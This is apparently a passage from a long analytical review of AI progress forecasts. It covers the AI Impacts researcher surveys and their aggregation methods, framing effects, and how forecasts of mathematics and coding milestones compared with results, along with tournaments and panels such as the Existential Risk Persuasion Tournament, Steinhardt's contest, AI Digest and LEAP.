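AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In 2016 and 2022 it used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. These are the years by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each event:

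| Survey | Responses | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 results. AI Impacts first gave the 2022 survey's forecast date for HLMI as 2059, in *2022 AI expert survey results*, and moved it by a year after correcting its data and code.

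AI Impacts did not publish its December 2024 survey until September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 of the replies, after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 18 years, down from 45 years in the 2016 survey.

A separate group, Baobao Zhang and colleagues, ran a similar survey in 2019 and reported it in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They received answers from 524 of the 2,652 researchers they contacted. They set a lower bar, asking when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The 50% date was 2060, close to the AI Impacts dates of 2016 and 2022, so expert opinion had hardly moved in the six years before ChatGPT. They also resurveyed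 some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to mean much.

### How three answers become a curve

AI Impacts defined a narrow task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could choose to build a system that does it and succeed within a year. A task can be feasible before anyone has done it. In 2023 each respondent considered four of the 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 forecasts.

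Each forecast consists of three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for the task to reach each probability of being feasible. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and estimated the probability that the task would be feasible by each. AI Impacts calls these the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings.

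Grace and colleagues excluded 555 of about 17,800 answers for being logically impossible, because the probability that an event would have happened by a later date was lower than the probability that it would have happened by an earlier one.

They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. They used the gamma distribution, in which the probability that the wait lasts about t years is proportional to

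t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

The parameter θ sets how far the curve stretches over time, and k sets its shape. When k is 1, the chance of the event happening in a given year, if it hasn't happened yet, stays constant. When k is greater than 1, that chance starts low and rises over time.

The last step is to average everyone's probabilities for each year. Imagine three respondents who all have curves with k = 1, but who see a 50% chance after 10, 20 and 200 years:

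| Years from now | First respondent | Second respondent | Third respondent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 29% | 3% | 28% |
| 20 | 75% | 50% | 7% | 44% |
| 30 | 88% | 65% | 10% | 54% |

The average reaches 50% after about 25 years, which becomes the group's forecast. Averaging the three dates would have given 77 years, and taking the middle one 20. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. A date such as 2047 therefore depends partly on the method, and few respondents may have had that year in mind.

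Averaging also lets a minority of respondents produce an early 10% date. In 2023 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, which could reflect a few people who thought it quite likely and many who thought it almost impossible. HLMI had not arrived by December 2026, but this is weak evidence about the forecast's quality, because the forecast gave it only a small chance of arriving that early.

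### Similar questions with very different answers

Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depended heavily on how the survey framed the question. In 2023, respondents who were asked when HLMI would reach given probabilities put the 50% point in 2040, while the answers of those who were asked how likely it was by given years put that point in 2057. AI Impacts gives the two framings equal weight, and the combined date was 2047.

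One possible reason is that estimates based on fixed years depend more on the fitted curve. For HLMI, the latest date in the question was 40 years away. If a respondent answered 10%, 20% and 40%, the year with a 50% chance had to be extrapolated from the curve. People may also be reluctant to give a high probability to something so dramatic when the question specifies the year. Nobody knows which framing is more accurate.

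The gap between high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), 69 years in the 2023 responses, is even larger and harder to defend. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers can also do every occupation, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differed, but the questions differed in several ways. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the FAOL question, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated, and thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that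 some people may also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or forecast adoption even though they were told to ignore it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although the survey asked only whether machines could do the work. If this mistake can appear in a review of forecasting methods, some respondents who answered the question in a few minutes probably made it too.

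Respondents may not interpret HLMI as it is defined. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls it "a very high bar" because it covers every task, including physical ones, and requires machines to be both better and cheaper. Machines better than people at every task would have to be better at mathematics too, yet respondents in 2023 expected HLMI three years before AI could solve a long-unsolved problem in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the gap was about 12 years. Many respondents probably had something less demanding in mind, such as a very capable general assistant.

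In a third method, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. If someone had worked in an area for five years and thought it had covered a fifth of the distance in that time, the rest would take another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years. Each projection covers only one area of AI, so it should be shorter than a forecast for all tasks, but the median is far closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL.

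Small changes in wording moved researchers' estimates of the date by decades, which suggests that they did not have firm views about it. Many probably made up a date when they saw the question. Wording affects other people's answers too. Grace and colleagues cite a study from the team behind the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting project, in which college graduates' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question's wording.

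The changes between surveys are better evidence than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts kept the wording nearly the same. From 2022 to 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. Both shifts were statistically significant among respondents given fixed probabilities. Even the framing that produced later dates in 2023 gave a shorter wait for HLMI (34 years) than the two framings combined had given in 2022 (37 years). Researchers came to expect faster progress, however they interpreted the questions.

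### What respondents expected after HLMI

Respondents also considered what would follow HLMI. One question presented the argument that AI would do nearly all research, including research on AI, and that this feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought this argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. Asked more directly, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of dramatically faster technological progress two years after HLMI, and an 80% chance after 30 years.

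The median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. By December 2024 the median had risen to 10% and the mean was 18%, according to Portfolio. The mean was higher because some respondents gave very large probabilities.

In the 2024 survey, 34% of respondents said faster AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while another 34% said slower progress would.

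### People who didn't reply

Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacts don't answer its surveys, and they may think differently from those who do. One reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), an online summary of the 2023 results, objected that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may not have opened the survey.

AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part, so its invitation described the subject only vaguely. It also offered everyone $50 or an equal donation to charity, after payment raised the response rate in a trial. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished. The response rate was 15%, which is fairly normal for a survey sent to so many people, and most groups that Grace and colleagues could compare responded at similar rates.

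Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. People with strong views on the future of AI therefore did not dominate the sample, which lessens concern about bias, but the forecasts are harder to trust because most came from people who had not given the question much thought.

The predicted dates depend on who is in the sample. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. The 2024 survey probably included too few people from the companies building the most advanced models, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts gets its names. Staff at those companies can see unreleased models, so the survey may have missed some of the best-informed people in the field.

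### The milestones

The preprint of the 2023 results states that respondents expected all but four of the 39 tasks to become feasible within ten years, but it lists six that would take longer. The journal version corrects the count to six, which leaves 33 tasks expected within ten years.

The table shows the dates at which respondents expected some of the tasks to have a 50% chance of being feasible. The dates from the 2016 survey come from Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018), *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Where a date from the 2023 survey is marked "by", respondents thought the task was at least 50% likely to be feasible by then.

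| Task | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open language model unaided | Not asked | By 2028 | Met |
| Build a payment-processing website | Not asked | By 2028 | Probably met |
| Produce a song that passes as a known artist's | 2027 | By 2028 | Unclear |
| Find and patch a security flaw | Not asked | By 2033 | Met in 2025 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 2050 | By 2033 | Met in 2025 |
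| Replicate a good machine-learning paper | Not asked | 2035 | Unclear |
| Research and write such a paper | Not asked | 2042 | Unclear |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | 2045 | Met in May 2026 |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem | Not asked | 2050 | Met by November 2026 |

Of these tasks, the 2016 and 2022 surveys included the same three. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys and later for 11. On average, they moved one year earlier, but a few moved much further. AI Impacts noted that the expected wait for AI to write a novel good enough for the New York Times bestseller list had fallen by more than half, with the forecast date now about 2030.

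AI systems could do the programming tasks by the dates researchers had forecast, or earlier. By 2026, OpenAI's agents were launching some training runs without help, which is harder than fine-tuning a small public model. Building a payment website is probably well within the ability of the best agents, since it is mostly ordinary software. In August 2025, in the final of a public contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 security flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws.

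The song is harder to judge. The listening tests described earlier did not use famous artists, and experienced fans of a particular singer would probably be harder to fool. Copyright and publicity law also give companies a reason not to offer such imitations, so a laboratory could have this ability without showing it.

It is similarly uncertain whether AI can write high-quality research papers. In April 2025, the best agent scored 21% on OpenAI's PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce recent machine-learning papers from scratch. Many newer models had been released by December 2026. In March 2025, Sakana AI reported that reviewers had given a paper written entirely by its AI system high enough marks for acceptance at a conference workshop. Workshops have lower standards than the main conference, and reviewers gave two other papers from the same system lower marks. The survey's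 term "high-quality" is also open to interpretation.

### Tasks that AI could already do

AI Impacts kept every task from 2016 on its list, and respondents also gave future dates to some that machines had already done. One was to write a good essay for a high-school history class. By October 2023, when the third survey went out, GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement US History exam, which includes essays. Another was to write simple Python code from a specification and examples, which Codex had been able to do in 2021. A third was to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. A program called Pluribus had beaten leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019.

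This is partly a result of the method. Respondents given the fixed-years framing were asked about three dates, the earliest of them ten years away. If they thought a task was already feasible, they could only answer 100% for all three. The gamma curve fitted to those answers would still reach 50% some time after the survey, because a gamma curve covers only future dates.

Respondents may also have read the tasks more strictly than the wording suggests. Pluribus did not enter the World Series of Poker, for instance, and a teacher might think that a fluent essay with an invented quotation doesn't deserve a good grade. Or they may not have known what the latest models could do, since someone who works on robot vision doesn't necessarily follow language models. All three explanations make the survey's near-term dates less useful, because a task forecast to be three years away may already have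 been achieved two years before the survey.

### Two famous mathematics problems

Respondents made their largest clear errors in mathematics. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 15 years before it could prove theorems good enough for a top journal, and about 20 years before it could solve a long-unsolved problem.

Computers then improved quickly at mathematics. In July 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). That November, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. The top human score was 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, but the result meets the survey's criterion and came 25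 years before the date respondents gave in 2016.

Unlike contest problems, research problems have no known solutions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the hundreds of open problems Paul Erdős posed during the twentieth century. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom used ChatGPT to write the site's code at a time when using a language model to help with the mathematics still seemed a distant prospect.

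In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures (The Washington Post, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026). Erdős conjectured in 1946 that as points are added to a flat surface, the most pairs that can be exactly the same distance apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. A result that settles a famous question after 80 years is clearly good enough for a leading journal, so this milestone arrived 19 years before the date from the 2023 survey.

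The hardest task on the list was to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of these in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. By 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. Shortly before OpenAI announced a solution to a second, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* said the remaining six were as far out of reach for AI as for people. OpenAI's Astra model had failed to solve them, though the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown thought more computing power might change that.

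In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as air or water moves, and engineers use approximate solutions to forecast weather and design aircraft. Mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether it can develop a point at which the speed becomes infinite. A computer simulation cannot settle this, because it only approximates particular flows for a limited time, while the question covers every possible smooth start. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that formal validation of OpenAI's solution could take several years and that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

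The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November 2026. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some simple ones, all lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average pattern. A standard formula estimates the number of primes below any given number. For a trillion, its estimate is about 38,000 too high, out of 37.6 billion primes. The proof shows that the error at a trillion cannot exceed about 1.1 million. For larger numbers, the limit grows roughly as the square root of the number multiplied by the number's logarithm.

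AI produced the proof, and a computer has checked it. In a computer-checked proof, every step is written in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each one follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. Readers need to confirm only that the formal statement at the top is the Riemann hypothesis, without having to trust the AI or search hundreds of pages of argument for a gap.

In October 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance of such a result by 2050. Todd reports that the median estimate in a December 2024 survey was about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came 21 months after that survey, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came two months later.

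If the chance had been the same every year, a 50% chance within 30 years would imply a 4.5% chance within the first two. A solution in 2026 was therefore very unlikely by the respondents' own estimates. The same advance, reinforcement learning on long written reasoning, led to the forecasting errors on the Putnam, publishable theorems and unsolved problems, so these errors are not independent. Respondents in October 2023 had not yet seen this advance. Those in December 2024 had seen o1, but apparently did not expect the method to help models progress from contest problems to research.

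Other experts also expected this to take longer. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a series of monthly surveys, gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

### Were the experts surprised?

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), published in the magazine Asterisk, the writer Scott Alexander compared researchers' 2016 forecasts with what had happened since and judged them about right. Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper argued in *Language models surprised us* (2023) that the progress of 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts.

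Alexander had a good case for the shorter forecasts. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2024 and good history essays in 2026, and it did both a few years early. But they also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop worker by about 2022, which was too soon. Grace and colleagues compared 18 of the tasks with the 2016 survey and found that later respondents gave later dates for 15 of them, which suggests that AI had not been beating the 2016 forecasts across the board.

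In 2023, Alexander could check only whether the tasks due by then had arrived. He could not yet tell that the forecast of 2050 for the Putnam was 25 years too late, or that the forecast of 2059 for publishable theorems was 33 years too late, because neither was due yet. The errors in the 2016 survey looked modest and balanced after seven years, but they look much larger and more one-sided after ten.

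The surveys support Cotra and Piper on the larger questions. Well-informed forecasters change their minds gradually unless something unexpected happens. The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in the 14 months that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers had evidently not expected models that good so soon. The dates for narrow tasks moved by only a year on average over the same 14 months, so the surprise was mostly about how general the models were and where they might lead. Researchers had seen little reason to change their forecasts for robots and games.

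## Forecasting tournaments and year-ahead forecasts

Many of the forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys are impossible to score because nobody agreed in advance what would count as, for example, a "high-quality" research paper. Organisers of forecasting tournaments try to avoid this problem by first writing rules for deciding each question. They then collect probabilities before a deadline and score the participants once the result is clear. Participants compete for money or a place on a public leaderboard, which gives them a reason to think harder than they would in a quick survey.

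Even careful rules for forecasting questions can leave gaps. *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) attracted 60 forecasters on Metaculus, a public website that combines its users' predictions. After GPT-4 scored 84.3% by running programs, one reader found nothing in the text of a Metaculus question that excluded the result, because the ban on calculators was in a comment on another page.

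### How a scoring rule punishes overconfidence

The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that some model will pass a given score by December. She could state that probability or a different one:

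| Stated probability | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Average penalty she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Stating 95% lowers her penalty by about 0.09 if the event happens but raises it by 0.41 if it doesn't. She expects to be wrong three times in ten, so exaggerating raises her average penalty. Her best strategy is to state what she believes, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper."

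Awarding a prize only for first place would weaken the incentive to forecast honestly, because with hundreds of entrants, someone who made reckless forecasts and got lucky will often beat everyone who gave honest ones. A leaderboard from a single tournament is therefore weak evidence about who forecasts best, especially if the questions are few and related.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher whose group had helped create MMLU and MATH, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people predicted what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be on 30 June of each of the next four years. The benchmarks were MMLU, MATH, a test of recognising actions in videos, and a test of robustness, which measures how well a program classifies small pictures subtly altered to fool it.

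| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Robustness to altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were above the forecasters' 90% intervals. Progress was slower than they expected only on the robustness benchmark, which worried Steinhardt because he regarded robustness as a measure of safety.

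The MATH result came from Minerva, which Google announced on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been too high. But a good forecast should have allowed for both outcomes, and this one gave almost no probability to a score near 50%. Similar jumps had happened before. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release.

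Perhaps the forecasters didn't try hard enough, since the prize money for each benchmark was $5,000 spread over four years, or about $20 per person for each date. Hypermind's software also limited how wide some of the forecasts could be. Steinhardt had evidence that there were other causes too. He had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026, with no limit on the width of their forecast. They gave a score above 50% only about a one-in-four chance, and Minerva reached that level four years early.

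Machine-learning researchers might have done even worse. Few had put a forecast on record, but Steinhardt was surprised in 2021 that the contestants expected 52% on MATH by 2025, since most people would score below half. He wrote that reaching 80% by about 2028 seemed "wild". OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% on MATH in September 2024.

### The second round

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasoning. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had thought a higher score slightly more likely than a lower one. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. The combined forecast on Metaculus was similar but a little higher for both, and Steinhardt judged it slightly better than his own.

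Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but badly on MMLU again, where the result fell far outside their range. In July 2022, their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%. Steinhardt objected at the time that just combining Minerva's methods with Chinchilla's could reach about 74%.

He attributed part of his success to listing the ways scores might improve. For MATH he considered changes like larger models, more mathematical training text and better use of written reasoning, and estimated how many points each might add. He thought that together they could easily add 14 points, but the actual gain was about 19. He had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more text of every kind, and that the next record might come from a model with less specialised mathematical training than Minerva. For MMLU he correctly expected most of the gain to come from larger general-purpose models.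 He concluded that he should leave more room for causes he hadn't thought of.

He also thought practice had taught him to make his intervals wide enough. His median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80.7%, close to the 80% median of the AI experts in another tournament, but his range went up to 97.5% and theirs to 95%. o1 scored 94.8%, just inside the experts' range.

Two benchmarks are very little evidence, as Steinhardt acknowledged, but they count against the idea that nobody could have forecast the progress of 2022 and 2023. The contest's format may have hurt the forecasts of Hypermind's users. One person who took part in several of these contests thought Hypermind's traders were less well informed and that seeing the current score beside the question pulled their forecasts towards that score.

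### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The other tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons, as well as superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record on short-term questions. Most of the superforecasters had been among the most accurate 2% of participants in one year of a large forecasting tournament sponsored by the US government, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

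The participants debated for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists began more worried about long-term threats, especially from AI, and neither side changed the other's views much, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong.

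By 2025, the organisers knew the answers to 38 short-term questions out of the tournament's total of 172. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
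| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. Benjamin Todd found the same when he compared several sets of forecasts in October 2026. Some superforecasters apparently hadn't been following the research. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva reached 50% at about the time they were answering. They raised this forecast considerably in the later stage.

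The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate on questions in the experts' own fields. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. Expecting fast technological progress made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate here. So the AI results don't show that the superforecasters were poor forecasters in general or that experts usually do better.

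Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that always predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend formula.

The choice of questions helps explain this. Many were about rare events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change formula gives a rare disaster zero probability of occurring within two years, which usually earns a perfect score. A sensible person who gives it 3% usually does slightly worse. On MATH, though, the no-change formula would have missed the 2022 result in Steinhardt's contest by 43 points, compared with the forecasters' 38. The finding is a good reason to check a trend before forecasting, but it doesn't show that human judgement adds nothing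 when a trend breaks.

The organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term views to trust. They found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and how worried they were about AI.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, though only five domain experts answered.

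### The Olympiad gold medal

Gemini Deep Think earned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by solving five of the six problems. As a group, superforecasters had given a medal by July 2025 a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%. Those forecasts would receive Brier penalties of 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the maximum of 1.

The gold medal was much less surprising by the time it came. Shortly before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that AlphaProof, Google's specialised system for writing formal proofs, had already solved four of the six problems in 2024. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that the medal mostly showed better reliability. The models had solved the five easy and medium problems and missed the hardest, which was among the three most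 difficult the contest had set since 2000. The result was weak evidence of new ability because earlier models could already solve easy and medium problems in similar contests.

In 2022, after Minerva, the Metaculus crowd's expected wait for an AI to win an Olympiad gold fell from about ten years to seven, which still put it in 2029. By early 2025, Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) had a median of April 2026, even though that question required the system's code to be public. These forecasts don't show that Metaculus users understood mathematics better than the tournament's participants, who had to forecast three years ahead and couldn't revise their answers after AlphaProof.

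### AI Digest's survey for 2025

Forecasters who looked only one year ahead, after seeing early reasoning models, did much better on benchmarks. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking readers to predict where AI would be by the end of 2025. The combined forecast was the median of the participants' medians. Epoch AI compared it with the results:

| | Starting value shown | Median forecast | Result |
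|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

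The two percentages for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath are from before and after OpenAI announced o3, which happened while the survey was open.

The 421 participants came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, far sooner than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Because they were unusually likely to expect fast progress, their good forecasts on benchmarks are weak evidence of how well most researchers would have done.

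The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards, and the combined median happened to fall almost exactly on the result. The OSWorld forecast is hard to judge because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks during the year, so the final score came from a noticeably different test. The RE-Bench result covered only five of the seven tasks.

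On Cybench, some participants thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Others thought the tasks looked hard and did not check the trend. The survey's starting score may also have been out of date. Government testers reported 45% for o1 in December 2024, ten points higher, though their testing conditions may have been different.

Revenue was the largest forecasting error. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the true total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median participant forecast 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for about 40% of the gap between the forecast and the result. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold in a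 year.

Participants had more mixed success forecasting risks. They thought it more likely than not that OpenAI would raise the danger levels it assigns to its own models for hacking and for acting autonomously, and both rose. They gave only a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would rise, but it did too. Many doubted that models could give beginners meaningful help with such weapons. Participants also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

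AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls it naive to argue that if these forecasters were right about benchmarks, they are probably also right about high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did no better on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, and did slightly worse. Two people can agree that a model will score 80% on a coding test next year and still disagree by decades about when AI will replace programmers.

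The leaderboard shows that expertise was no disadvantage. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third, and the well-known forecaster Peter Wildeford came 14th. But there were so few questions that small changes in the results could have changed the top rankings.

### The LEAP panel

Participants in AI Digest's survey were self-selected, so it could not show what established experts thought. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three monthly surveys.

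*Introducing LEAP* reports that experts in computer science, economics and industry made similar forecasts on average. Forecasts varied far more within each group than between the group averages. Members of the public usually expected less progress than the experts.

Several of the benchmark forecasts proved too low within months. The median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to be 75% by 2030, and 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of at least 90%. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the harder Tier 4 problems in September 2026, so models have almost certainly passed 75% on the problems the forecast covered, about four years early.

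In November and December 2025, the panel forecast scores on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that the hard part had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best earlier models had each solved one. Earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so only two of GPT-5.2's five solutions were new. The forecast was still clearly too low, but one lucky solution adds almost seven percentage points on a test this small.

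The panel's median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 settled the question. A 60% forecast receives a Brier penalty of just 0.16. The penalty would have been the same if the proof had come in 2039, so a question with one distant deadline can't show that a forecaster expected progress to take 14 years longer than it did.

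By spring 2026 the panel was forecasting METR's time horizons. The longest 80% horizon was then about 1.5 hours. By the end of the year, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

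The medians almost exactly match an extrapolation of METR's older trend. An hour and a half, doubling every 207 days from the start of the survey, would reach 3.5 hours by the end of December. If it doubled every 129 days, the rate METR has measured since 2023, it would reach nearly six hours. The panel may have trusted the longer record more, or may not have known about the faster trend.

Cotra had a similar experience with her own forecasts. She predicted software time horizons in January 2026, and by early March she thought the numbers were much too conservative. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she reviewed ten non-numerical predictions five months before they were due. One was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She had assumed this was now plainly wrong, but when she checked, the case was less clear.

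In the survey that asked for time horizon forecasts, the panel's experts and superforecasters also expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. The superforecasters' expectations rose more. Even so, the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence was 2050.

### LEAP's scenario question

One of LEAP's most quoted results was wrong as first published. The panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI could write prize-worthy novels and outperform any human software engineer. The first version of the report put the average expert's probability at 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress.

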